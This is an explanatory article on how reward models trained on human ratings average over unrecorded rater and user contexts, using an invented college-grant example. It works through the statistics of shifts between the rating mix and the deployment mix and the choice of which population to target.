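# Mismatch between hidden-context distributions in rating data and deployment

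## What a utility learned from ratings averages over

A utility function assigns a number to each possible choice, with higher numbers for better choices. Developers of AI systems can seldom write such a function down, so they fit one to ratings. People score a sample of answers or actions, and a learning algorithm finds the function that best predicts the scores. But the raters differ, as do their moods, instructions and circumstances, and the algorithm usually has no record of these differences. The number it assigns to an answer is therefore an average over them, weighted by how often each occurred in the data. If the mix is different among the people the system later serves, the average can be wrong for them even though every rating was honest and accurate.

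Developers now use such data mainly to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on human judgments to score outputs, then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, where a person preferred one answer in each pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how the two methods are mathematically connected.

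### Alternatives, inputs and hidden contexts

An *alternative*, a, is the thing that somebody rates, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot's action. The *observed input*, x, is whatever else the learned model receives, such as the user's request. The *hidden context*, z, is anything that affects the rating but that the learned model does not receive. The utility of alternative a in context z is u(a,z), or u(x,a,z) when the observed input also matters.

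The term "hidden context" is older than language models. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, used it in describing programs that learn from a stream of examples while something outside their data changes the right answer. In one of their examples, "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa. They also describe a program that learned when to move work between computers in a cluster. Its data included the lengths of the processor and disk queues but not the type of work a machine was doing, which affected whether the machine was really overloaded.

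*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the idea to human feedback and supplied the notation u(a,z). The paper argues that hidden context is nearly always present when the training data are people's preferences, and that it comes in very different kinds.

The most obvious kind of hidden context is the rater's identity. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses from the same pool of language model outputs for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Raters of the same response gave different scores in about 85% of cases, though this counts even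 a one-point difference on the five-point scale. A model that receives the response without the rater's identity has to produce one score for all raters.

The same person may also judge differently from one week to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress or distressing material changes what raters reward, and they express the training signal as an average over the distribution of rater states in the data. Random changes in mood around a stable judgment would average out as labels accumulate, but strain that pushes judgments in the same direction for months would not. This is still a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and testing will be difficult because preference data sets seldom record workload, breaks or what a rater looked at earlier.

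Sometimes the missing fact is about the user, not the rater. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected advice on health and money from three leading chatbots and had another language model judge how safe it was. With no information about the user, the judge scored the advice 5 out of 7 ("safe"). Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it scored the same advice 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), while for users of low vulnerability it scored the advice 5 to 6. The study did not validate the judge against human experts on any scale, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), giving evaluators the missing context for vague queries such as "Is coffee good for you?" raised their agreement by 3 to 10 percentage points and in some cases reversed which of two models ranked higher.

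Finally, raters may follow different instructions. In some comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set, raters picked the more helpful answer, and in others they picked the more harmless one. Once a developer pools the two parts, the labelling criterion is a hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and one on the whole, and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the model trained on harmlessness labels for 3.7%, and the model trained on both for 25.1%. But the harmlessness model did no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer to an innocent question. The three models were in effect trained on different mixes of the same two criteria, and they scored answers differently as a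 result.

### The average that least squares finds

The effect of the mix is easiest to work out for numerical scores. Some reward models do learn from such scores. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained models to predict human ratings on a five-point scale by minimising the squared error, and found them about as good as models trained on pairwise comparisons of the same answers. (Comparisons lead to a different kind of average, which needs its own treatment.)

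Let P be the *rating mix*, the distribution of hidden contexts in the rating data. Fix one alternative a, and suppose for the moment that there is no other input. The model must give a single number c for this alternative, while the ratings vary with z. With a large amount of data the average squared error of c is

E_P[(c − u(a,z))²] = c² − 2c · E_P[u(a,z)] + E_P[u(a,z)²].

The last term does not contain c. The derivative of the rest is 2c − 2 · E_P[u(a,z)], which is zero when

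c = E_P[u(a,z)].

The second derivative is positive, so this is the minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result this way, one alternative at a time, for a model that can give each alternative its own number. Random rater errors do not change the result if they average to zero. With finite data or a less flexible model, the result holds only approximately.

### The grant example

An invented example shows what this average does. An assistant helps school students with college admissions, and it can include or omit information about a grant for low-income students. Students score its answers out of 10.

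| | Low-income students | High-income students |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the grant information | 8 | 4 |
| Score without it | 5 | 5 |
| Share of the ratings | 20% | 80% |
| Share of the students served | 50% | 50% |

The last row is the *deployment mix*, Q: the distribution of hidden contexts among the people and situations that the system serves. Income is the hidden context, because the assistant's utility model receives only the request and the answer. Under the rating mix, the answer with the information has a mean of

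0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8,

and the answer without it has a mean of 5. A system that picks the higher number leaves the information out, a choice that reverses under the deployment mix.

No student gave a 4.8 to the answer with the information. The fitted value is 3.2 points too low for one group and 0.8 too high for the other, which leaves an average squared error of 0.2 × 3.2² + 0.8 × 0.8² = 2.56. More ratings from the same mix would make the estimate of 4.8 more precise but would not reduce this error.

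The example adapts a scenario from Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which the customers of such an assistant are mostly high-income and the information concerns the Pell Grant, a US aid programme. In their version, the information helps low-income students greatly and bothers the others only slightly, so expected utility favours including it, and a least-squares fit to scores would get the choice right. The harm comes from learning from comparisons, which count a mild preference as much as a desperate need. In the version here, high-income students dislike the information enough to pull the mean below 5, so the averaging method works as it should and the harm comes only from the mix of students.

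Both versions treat the scores as comparable, so that an 8 from one student means as much as an 8 from another. Least squares makes the same assumption whenever it pools people's scores.

### When the context goes with the request

A real model also receives the observed input x. The derivation still works if one sorts the ratings into groups with the same request and the same alternative and repeats it within each group. The best fit is then

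E_P[u(x,a,z) | x,a] = Σ_z P(z | x,a) · u(x,a,z),

the *conditional-mean utility*. It weights each context by how common that context is among the ratings of this particular answer to this particular request. If the context has nothing to do with either, P(z | x,a) is simply P(z) and the formula reduces to the plain mean.

A student's request is often connected to their income. Suppose that low-income students gave 40% of the ratings on requests that mention fees, against 20% of ratings overall. For those requests, the answer with the grant information has a mean of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6, which is above 5, so the assistant would include the information. The request is then a partial stand-in for income, but the 60% of ratings from high-income students still lower the score for every low-income student who asks about fees.

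The alternative a also appears after the conditioning bar. Students may decide whether to rate an answer. If those who dislike the grant information mostly close the window without rating it, the two answers' averages cover different groups of students, and the gap between them partly reflects who responded.

P thus depends on whom the developers recruited, how many items each person rated, what instructions they received and who chose to answer. Data cleaning changes it further. For their preference labels, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar annotations of each task and discarded the roughly 10% of tasks where even those three differed widely. This reasonably guards against careless work, but it also removes raters who disagree for good reason. A developer can also inherit a mix without gathering any ratings. The final stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training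 a language model, optimises against an existing open reward model and collects no new human labels, so whatever mix shaped that reward model's scores carries over into the new system.

The fitted function returns 4.8, as it would if every student, rich or poor, had scored the answer 4.8. Infinitely many combinations of rich and poor students' shares and scores average to 4.8, so nobody can tell from the function which combination produced it.

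### Covariate shift and hidden-context shift

A reward model has to generalize to requests and answers that were not in its training data. It also has to generalize from the sampled raters to a broader population of users, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. According to *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025), much of the existing work on such transfers deals with *covariate shift*, where how often inputs occur changes but the outcome for any given input stays the same. For example, more students may ask about deadlines and fewer about essays in spring than in autumn, but a given answer about essays is equally good in both seasons. A flexible model with enough ratings of both kinds of request does not need to change.

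In a *hidden-context shift*, the mix of hidden contexts changes while the utilities within each context stay the same. When the low-income share rises from 20% of raters to 50% of users, low-income students still value the grant information at 8 and high-income students at 4.

Whether this is covariate shift depends on what counts as an input. If the developer gives the model each student's income, the input is the pair (x,z). Some pairs have become more common and others rarer, but the outcome for each pair is unchanged. This is covariate shift, and a model fitted to the old ratings remains correct because it holds separate scores for the two groups. If the model isn't given income, the distribution of inputs may be unchanged, since the students may send exactly the same requests as before. Yet the mean utility of the same answer to the same request has changed from Σ_z P(z | x,a) · u(x,a,z)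 to Σ_z Q(z | x,a) · u(x,a,z). Without z among the inputs, this can't be distinguished from a change in the utility of the answer itself, such as would occur if the students had changed their minds about the grant.

Statisticians call a change in the outcome for a given input *concept shift*. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, trace it and several other kinds of shift to changes in unobserved variables. When such a variable influences both the inputs and the outcome, a change in its distribution can alter the frequency of inputs, the frequency of outcomes and the relation between them all at once. The relation given the unobserved variable stays stable, but this can't be seen in data that omit the variable. In one of their simulations, the outcome rose with the input inside every environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope.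 Several methods designed to withstand distribution shift made much the same mistake. These results concern prediction in general, not ratings in particular, but a utility learned from ratings averages over an unrecorded variable in the same way.

A developer who watches only the mean score of each answer therefore cannot tell a change in the mix of raters from a change in their tastes. Suppose the mean score of the answer with the grant information rises from 4.8 to 5.2. The low-income share of the raters may have grown from 20% to 30%, or every student may have come to like the information 0.4 points more. If the mix changed, the old scores are still right for each group and the developer only needs to reweight them. If tastes changed, the developer needs new ratings. The individual scores can distinguish these two cases, since the changed mix gives 30% eights and 70% fours, while the general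 change of taste gives 20% at 8.4 and 80% at 4.4. But 30% eights and 70% fours would also result if the mix stayed the same and one in eight high-income students came to score the information 8. To rule this out, the developer needs a record of income, or of something that varies with it.

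## How a change in the mix changes the best choice

To choose between two alternatives, a and b, a system needs only the difference between their utilities, d(z) = u(a,z) − u(b,z). In the invented grant example, let a be the answer with the grant information and b the answer without it. Then d is 8 − 5 = +3 for a low-income student and 4 − 5 = −1 for a high-income student. A change in the mix of students changes the best choice only if it changes the sign of the average d.

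### The threshold

If a share q of the students have low incomes, the mean of d is

3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1,

which is zero at q = 0.25. Above that share it is better to include the information, and below it to leave it out.

| Low-income share of students served | Mean of d | Better choice | Loss per student from omitting the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 | Omit | 0 |
| 20% (as in the ratings) | −0.2 | Omit | 0 |
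| 25% | 0 | Either | 0 |
| 30% | +0.2 | Include | 0.2 |
| 50% (as in deployment) | +1.0 | Include | 1.0 |

The last column shows the *regret*, the utility lost by taking the chosen alternative instead of the best one under the deployment mix. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (Lei, Sahoo and Wager, 2023) defines it the same way for medical and social programmes, as the gap between the mean outcomes of the chosen policy and the best policy for the target population. Among the students served, including the information would give an average score of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. Omitting it gives 5, so the regret is 1.0 per student. This average combines a loss of 3 points for each low-income student with a gain of 1 point for each high-income student. The regret is measured against the best single answer for everyone, but an assistant that knew each student's income could reach an average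 of 6.5.

Economists face the same problem when they apply the result of a trial to a new population. Spini (2021), in *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, considers a policy with a positive average effect τ(1) in one group and a negative one, τ(0), in another. The overall effect is zero when the share of the group that benefits is

p* = −τ(0) / (τ(1) − τ(0)).

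With effects of 3 and −1, this gives 1/4, the threshold above. Spini measures the robustness of a finding by the smallest shift that would overturn it. In the grant example, that shift is the five percentage points between 20% and 25%, and the actual shift is 30 points.

### The covariance identity

A short formula gives the change in the mean even when there are many hidden contexts and so no single share to vary. It uses the *importance weight* w(z) = Q(z)/P(z), the ratio of a context's share in deployment to its share in the data. Developers who know the context of each rating can use these weights to correct the average. The size of the error also depends on these weights. They are defined only under *overlap*, which means that every context met in deployment also occurs in the rating data, because otherwise the formula would divide by zero.

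The average weight in the data is always 1, because

E_P[w] = Σ_z P(z) · Q(z)/P(z) = Σ_z Q(z) = 1.

By the same cancellation, the weighted mean of d in the data is its mean in deployment:

E_P[w·d] = Σ_z P(z) · (Q(z)/P(z)) · d(z) = E_Q[d].

The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Therefore

Cov_P(w,d) = E_P[w·d] − E_P[w] · E_P[d] = E_Q[d] − E_P[d].

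In the grant example, low-income students have a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and high-income students a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted mean is 0.2 × 2.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.625 × (−1) = 1.0. The covariance is the difference between this and the unweighted mean, 1.0 − (−0.2) = 1.2.

A covariance is the product of a correlation and two standard deviations. The change in the mean thus depends on how uneven the weights are, how much d varies between contexts, and whether d is high in the contexts that the data underrepresent. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.75 for w and 1.6 for d, and the correlation is 1, so the product is again 1.2. With only two contexts, the correlation is always 1 or −1 if both quantities vary. With many contexts, it can be close to zero, and then even very uneven weights hardly move the mean. In experiments, according to *Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision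 in the Analysis of A/B Tests* (2023), an unrepresentative sample biases the estimated effect for a population only if it is unrepresentative in some characteristic that also predicts variation in the effect.

Two published results have the same structure. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, studies what happens when researchers reweight an experiment but leave out a variable that matters, and expresses the remaining bias through the correlation between the errors in the weights and the individual effects. The other result is due to the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, and *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) restates it. If a fraction f of a finite population ends up in a sample, the error of the sample mean is exactly

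ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population and ρ is the correlation between the outcome and being in the sample.

Meng's formula shows why a larger sample may not help. Suppose the assistant serves 1,000 students, half of them with low incomes, and 50 low-income and 200 high-income students rate both answers. For d, the correlation is about −0.35, the square root is 1.73 and the standard deviation is 2, so the error is −1.2. If the developer instead recruits 500 raters in the same proportions, the square root falls to 1, but the correlation strengthens to −0.6 and the error is still −1.2.

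More ratings from the old mix improve only the apparent precision of the estimate. As Meng puts it, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If the assistant served many more students and 1,000 of them rated both answers in the old mix, the mean difference of −0.2 would have a standard error of about 0.05. The difference would then be four standard errors below zero, giving the developer strong statistical evidence for the wrong choice.

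### A bound from the size of the shift

The identity requires d in every context, which a developer may not know. A cruder formula needs only the range of d and the size of the shift. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of contexts. When the contexts are separate categories, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in their shares:

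TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ_z |Q(z) − P(z)|.

For the grant example this is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. It is also the smallest share of people who would have to change category to turn one mix into the other.

Let m be the lowest value of d and R its range, the highest value minus the lowest. The shares in each mix add up to 1, so subtracting m from every d(z) does not affect the difference between the two means:

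E_Q[d] − E_P[d] = Σ_z (Q(z) − P(z)) · (d(z) − m).

Every d(z) − m lies between 0 and R. The contexts with a larger share in Q gain TV(P,Q) in total, so their terms add up to at most R · TV(P,Q). The other contexts lose the same total, so their terms add up to no less than −R · TV(P,Q). Hence

|E_Q[d] − E_P[d]| ≤ R · TV(P,Q).

*Partially ordered models* (2010) gives a proof along these lines and adds that the two sides are equal when there are only two contexts. The example therefore meets the bound exactly, since the range is 3 − (−1) = 4 and 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. No smaller multiple of the range would work as a general bound because, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains, the total variation distance is the largest difference in means that any function with a range of at most 1 can produce.

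The bound gives a test of whether the choice is safe from a given shift. The *margin* is the mean of d in the rating data. A shift can cancel the margin only if R · TV(P,Q) is at least as large as the margin's absolute value. In the example, the shift must be at least 0.2/4 = 0.05, the five percentage points found earlier. If the developer didn't know how groups differ, only that scores run from 0 to 10, d could lie anywhere between −10 and +10. R would then be 20, and the test would guarantee the choice only against shifts of less than one percentage point.

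Similarly, regret can never exceed R · TV(P,Q) minus the size of the old margin. When the best choice reverses, part of the change in the mean cancels that margin and the rest is regret, which here is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0.

### Shifts that leave the ranking alone

Suppose that context adds the same amount to every alternative, so that u(a,z) = v(a) + s(z). Here v(a) is the quality of the alternative and s(z) might be the severity or leniency of a rater. Then

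d(z) = v(a) + s(z) − v(b) − s(z) = v(a) − v(b).

Replacing lenient raters with harsh ones lowers every average by the same amount. The context cancels, so d is constant and no change in the mix can affect the ranking.

Four people rated creative proposals for *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of how teams make decisions with generative AI. Their mean scores ranged from 3.05 for the harshest rater to 5.36 for the most lenient. Every rater scored all 148 submissions, so additive differences in severity cancel when one compares teams, and adjusting for them did not change the results. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, was close to zero because it counts differences in average severity as disagreement. A low alpha therefore does not prove that a ranking is fragile. However, the raters' differences were not purely additive. Their scores for the teams correlated at between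 0.35 and 0.55, which may reflect real differences in taste as well as random error, and another panel might have ranked some teams differently.

A harsh rater doesn't necessarily subtract the same number of points from every text, either. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that people rating the same translations often gave very different scores, apparently because some raters considered an error minor and others considered it major. A rater who judges errors more severely takes more points off a text with many errors than off a text with few. If a harsh rater doubles every penalty, d doubles but keeps its sign, so the ranking stays the same however the mix changes. But if raters disagree about *which* errors are serious, d can have different signs for different raters, so a change in the mix can change the ranking.

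A change in the mix can't change the best choice if d has the same sign in every context, however much its size varies. If high-income students scored the answer with the grant information 5.5 instead of 4, d would be +3 for one group and +0.5 for the other, so its average would be positive for any mix of the two.

A shift can also change d's average without affecting the choice, if it further favors the option already chosen. If the assistant served only high-income students, the mean of d would fall from −0.2 to −1.0. The utility model's estimate would be off by 0.8, but omitting the information would still be the better choice, by a wider margin than the model estimated.

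Covariate shift is often harmless too, because a model that receives the request as input can give a separate answer to each one. Lei and colleagues point out that, for treatment policies, a shift in observed characteristics doesn't change the best policy if nothing restricts the choice of policy. But a system that must apply one rule to all requests has to trade them off against each other, so the best rule can depend on how often each request occurs.

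### Uneven assignment of raters

Additive severity cancels only if the same mix of raters scores both alternatives. Take two invented answers, A and B, worth 7 and 6. Harsh raters subtract 2 points from whatever they rate. Everyone, harsh or lenient, would score A one point above B. But suppose harsh raters happen to give 80% of A's ratings and 20% of B's. Then A averages

7 − 0.8 × 2 = 5.4,

and B averages

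6 − 0.2 × 2 = 5.6.

Suppose harsh raters score every answer 2 points lower, and they give 80% of the better answer's ratings but only 20% of the worse answer's. The better answer's true lead is 1 point, but its measured lead is 1 + (0.8 − 0.2) × (−2) = −0.2, so the worse answer ranks higher. The ranking reverses once the better answer's share of harsh raters exceeds the worse answer's by more than 50 percentage points.

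The cause here is P(z | x,a), the mix of raters behind each answer's ratings, and a developer has to check it for each answer. Comparing the overall rating mix with the deployment mix would not reveal the problem. If A and B receive equally many ratings, harsh raters give half of all the ratings, so a developer who found that half of all users were just as harsh would see no mismatch.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found a case of this in the records of micro1, a company that uses an AI agent to interview job candidates by video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored recordings in every batch. A second joined in late May, took about half of each batch from then on, and scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first on the same batches. The comparison was between earlier and later versions of the agent instead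 of two answers, but the arithmetic is the same. The change in the raw mean is the change in the agent plus the change in each reviewer's share times that reviewer's severity. Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw mean rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. Adjusted for the reviewers, it rose by 0.48, so the change of reviewers hid most of the improvement by lowering the raw mean by 0.34 (the figures are rounded).

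The adjustment was possible because the two reviewers' batches overlapped. Within a batch, both reviewers score the same agent, so a gap between their scores measures the difference in their severity, as long as neither gets harder interviews. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater on all batches. As a check, they looked at the first reviewer's scores alone, which need no adjustment. Those scores rose slightly faster than the adjusted average.

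Each criterion needed its own adjustment for severity. The new reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than the first on delays in the agent's speech but only 0.13 harsher on the structure of the conversation, and reported fewer critical failures. Subtracting one constant from all the scores would have left errors in the individual criteria, and the company might have repaired the wrong fault. The adjustment also could not remove the effect of changes in the candidates. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% during the spring, and the recordings contained no information about the job, so some of the measured change in the agent could be due to a change in whom it interviewed.

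### Margin and variation before the size of the shift

The size of a shift in the mix is therefore a poor guide to whether the choice is still right. In the grant example, a fall in the low-income share from 20% to zero changes nothing, but a rise from 20% to 30% reverses the choice. Even a shift that moves most users from one context to another is harmless if d is the same in both. When the two alternatives are nearly tied, a tiny shift is enough to reverse the choice.

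Near-ties are common at the top of rankings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers from different language models, and found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough to change the top-ranked model. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges, it took the removal of 92 of 3,355 votes. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so an ordinary change in who votes would rarely have as large an effect per vote. Rankings were easier to change where the scores were closer.

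When the best choice first reverses, the two options are still nearly equal, so picking the wrong one loses little. If the low-income share were 26%, the regret from omitting the grant information would be only 0.04 points per student. It would then grow by 0.04 points for each further percentage point, a rate set by the range of d. The margin shows how close a reversal is, and the range of d shows how quickly the loss grows after it. A designer should look at both before trying to measure the shift itself.

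The margin alone can be a misleading guide to how large a shift would reverse a choice. Spini applied the smallest-shift measure to an Oregon experiment that offered low-income adults the chance to enrol in public health insurance. The offer raised the share of women who had a mammogram by 5.65 percentage points and lowered the share of people with out-of-pocket medical expenses by 5.79 points. Although the two effects are nearly equal in size, the shift needed to cancel the first was 0.173 and the shift needed to cancel the second was 0.327, measured in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger when two distributions are easier to tell apart. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.060 and 0.102.

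Spini then compared the larger figure with how far each US state's eligible population differed from the participants. On the characteristics that census data cover, 24 states were close enough to guarantee that the insurance would still reduce out-of-pocket expenses. The census data lacked the experiment's indicator of health. If differences in health doubled the distance, only Oregon, Colorado and Washington would still be close enough. The guarantee also assumes that the effect within each group is the same everywhere.

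Preferences can vary much more across some kinds of context than others. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compared how different groups of people ranked language models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, against 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. For a ranking like this one, a panel unbalanced by age is probably a more serious problem than one equally unbalanced by ethnicity. Unrecorded differences matter in the same way. *Externally Valid Policy Choice* (2022) finds that the more a policy's effects vary among people with the same observed characteristics, the more a shift in the population can lower welfare.

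The relevant variation is in d, which the spread of scores for a single answer does not reveal. Harsh and lenient raters can give the same answer very different scores yet agree on which answer is better. If the same person scores both answers, the developer can calculate that person's d by subtracting one score from the other. In the grant example, the developer would find a difference of +3 for 20% of the raters and −1 for the other 80%, even without a record of their incomes. If different people score the two answers, the scores cannot be paired, and many different distributions of d would fit them equally well.

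## Choosing the target mix and testing whether the mismatch matters

Whether a rating mix is wrong depends on the target mix, and choosing that target is partly a moral decision. In the invented grant example, the target has so far been the students the assistant serves, half of whom have low incomes. A developer could instead choose the students who will use the assistant next year, or everyone affected by its answers. The developer also has to decide whether to give equal weight to each person or to each request. These decisions have to be made before any statistical test because they can reverse its result.

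### Current users, expected users or everyone affected

Current users are the easiest group to count, and they receive the answers. But who uses a system depends partly on how well it has served them. Low-income students who never hear about the grant have less reason to come back. If enough of them left that their share fell below 25%, leaving out information about the grant would become the best choice for the students who remained. At 20%, the users would match the rating mix exactly, so the developer would see no problem.

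Aiming at expected users avoids this problem. It also suits the way developers use ratings, since a reward model may shape a system for months after the raters have finished. If a school district with mostly low-income students is about to sign up, last month's users may not represent the users the system will soon have. However, the developer then has to rely on a forecast, and may be tempted to predict the customers it wants instead of those it is likely to get.

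If the target mix covers everyone affected, it includes people who never use the assistant, such as a classmate applying for the same grant as a user. There is a good case for counting them, since a system can benefit its users at other people's expense. They are also the hardest to count. The classmate is affected by what happens to the grant money, and helpfulness ratings don't measure that, so reweighting the existing ratings would not be enough.

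For some hidden contexts, the target shares can't be found by counting a population. When some raters judge helpfulness and others judge harmlessness, the shares express how much each criterion should matter. Rater state raises a similar difficulty, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask "whose preferences, in what state, define alignment?" A developer may reasonably want the judgments of rested raters even if many users are tired when they read the answers.

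### Counting people or requests

Suppose the assistant serves 100 low-income students, who send one request each, and 100 high-income students, who send four each. Low-income students are half of the users but make a fifth of the requests.

| | Low-income share | Mean of d | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person counts equally | 50% | +1.0 | Include the grant information |
| Each request counts equally | 20% | −0.2 | Omit it |

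Low-income students gave 20% of these same ratings, which is badly unbalanced for the first target but exactly right for the second. The two ways of counting agree as long as each high-income student sends fewer than three times as many requests as each low-income student, because the low-income share of requests is then above 25%.

One reason to count requests is that each score measures the value of one answer. If the answers include the information, low-income students gain 100 × 3 = 300 points and the others lose 400 × 1 = 400, a net loss of 100. Another reason is that someone who relies on the assistant every day has more at stake than someone who tried it once.

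But this sum is right only if a student's fourth irrelevant reminder about the grant is as annoying as the first. If only the first bothered them, the annoyance would total 100 points and including the information would produce a net gain of 200. Counting requests also gives heavy users the most influence, and people may use a system rarely because it serves them badly or because they have little time or a poor internet connection. A public service that owes every student equal consideration therefore has good reason to count people. Counting requests is easier to defend for a tool whose benefits and harms recur with every answer.

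### Where the shares come from and when to remeasure them

It is safer to choose the target mix first and then look for figures that fit it. Otherwise, the choice can easily default to whatever the available data measure. Server logs count requests, a survey of account holders counts people, and school enrolment figures or a census also count people who have never used the system.

Even careful sampling may match a target only roughly. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they recruited about 300 people each to match simplified census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, but the samples were still somewhat skewed compared with recent census data. Elsewhere they set quotas to get a similar number of participants from each region of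 the world, because the recruitment platform's workers were concentrated in Europe and North America. Such quotas aim for equal weight per region rather than per person. All the participants were English-speaking online workers, and matching them on age, ethnicity and gender does not make them typical in other ways.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. These samples are a sound basis for statements about each country. But pooling equally large national samples would give each Italian more than 20 times the weight of each Indian, and a particular chatbot's users may differ from the general population of any country.

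Shares also go out of date, and they may do so faster than preferences. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 of the PRISM participants after two years. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%, so these people's shares of the world's requests must have changed a great deal. Yet when shown the description of good AI behaviour that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Of the specific wishes in these descriptions, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

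This suggests remeasuring the mix more often than collecting new ratings, especially when measuring it by counting requests. The evidence on preferences is weaker than the 92% implies, because people readily agree with their own words. And in the original PRISM data, the qualities people called important in a survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for preferring actual answers.

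How often a developer should remeasure the mix depends on how far it is from the threshold where the best choice changes. In the grant example, a developer who counts people can wait, because the low-income share would have to fall from 50% to 25% to reach the threshold. A developer who counts requests is only five percentage points away, and should remeasure after any event that could bring in new users, such as a price cut or a launch in another region.

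### What to record about raters

A developer can reweight a group's ratings only if they know which raters belong to the group and what share of the target mix it makes up. It makes sense to start with characteristics that have known target shares, and to ask raters about them in the same words as the census or user survey. An anonymous but permanent identifier for each rater is just as useful, because it links a person's ratings even when nobody knows which characteristic matters. Each rating also needs a date, the instruction version and a note of any answers the rater skipped. Because such profiles can be sensitive, Kirk and Whitefield's team used pseudonymous identifiers and let participants decline to answer demographic questions.

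Records of rater state are rarer. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the available preference data often include timestamps and sometimes rater identifiers. Their audit framework (published in July 2026, revised in September) uses these in place of the missing records of workload and exposure. Gaps between timestamps show how long sessions lasted, and the share of sensitive prompts in a rater's recent work approximates exposure. If labels change abruptly on the day of a new rulebook or contractor policy, the cause may be the working conditions rather than the answers.

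What the framework demonstrates is mostly arithmetic. If strain affects a fraction f of the labels and changes the probability of preferring some answer by δ, the overall probability changes by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, that is 3 points. Shared conditions also make the data less informative than they look. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then each group's variance is inflated by a factor of

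1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9,

and the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. These inputs are illustrations. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among raters who label data for RLHF.

Psychological strain is well documented among content moderators and people who label harmful material, but there is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that strained raters favour answers that immediately validate the user's feelings and delay any advice. They plan a pilot with 200 prompts and three successive versions of the open model Tulu 3. It would test whether their text measures reliably detect that style, but could not establish that strain caused it. Testing their most direct prediction, that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure, would require records that only the companies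 hold.

A developer that employs raters can test this much more directly than outsiders. It could log shifts, breaks and previous tasks, and give the same raters the same comparison at the start and end of a shift.

### How much utility varies with hidden context

If utilities hardly vary with hidden context, no mismatch in the mix can do much harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed *distributional preference learning* to estimate this variation when nobody has recorded the context. For each alternative, the method fits a distribution of utilities instead of a single number. One version uses a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a), and models the probability that a beats b as

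Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method can estimate the spread because it affects how much an answer's success depends on its opponent. An answer with a narrow distribution beats almost every weaker answer and loses to almost every stronger one. An answer with a very wide distribution wins about half the time against either.

A single number then summarises the whole data set:

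r² = Var[μ(a)] / ( Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²] ).

The numerator is the variance of the mean utilities across alternatives. The denominator is that variance plus the average variance within each alternative. An r² of 1 means the alternative alone determines the utility, and 1 − r² is the share of the variance that comes from hidden context.

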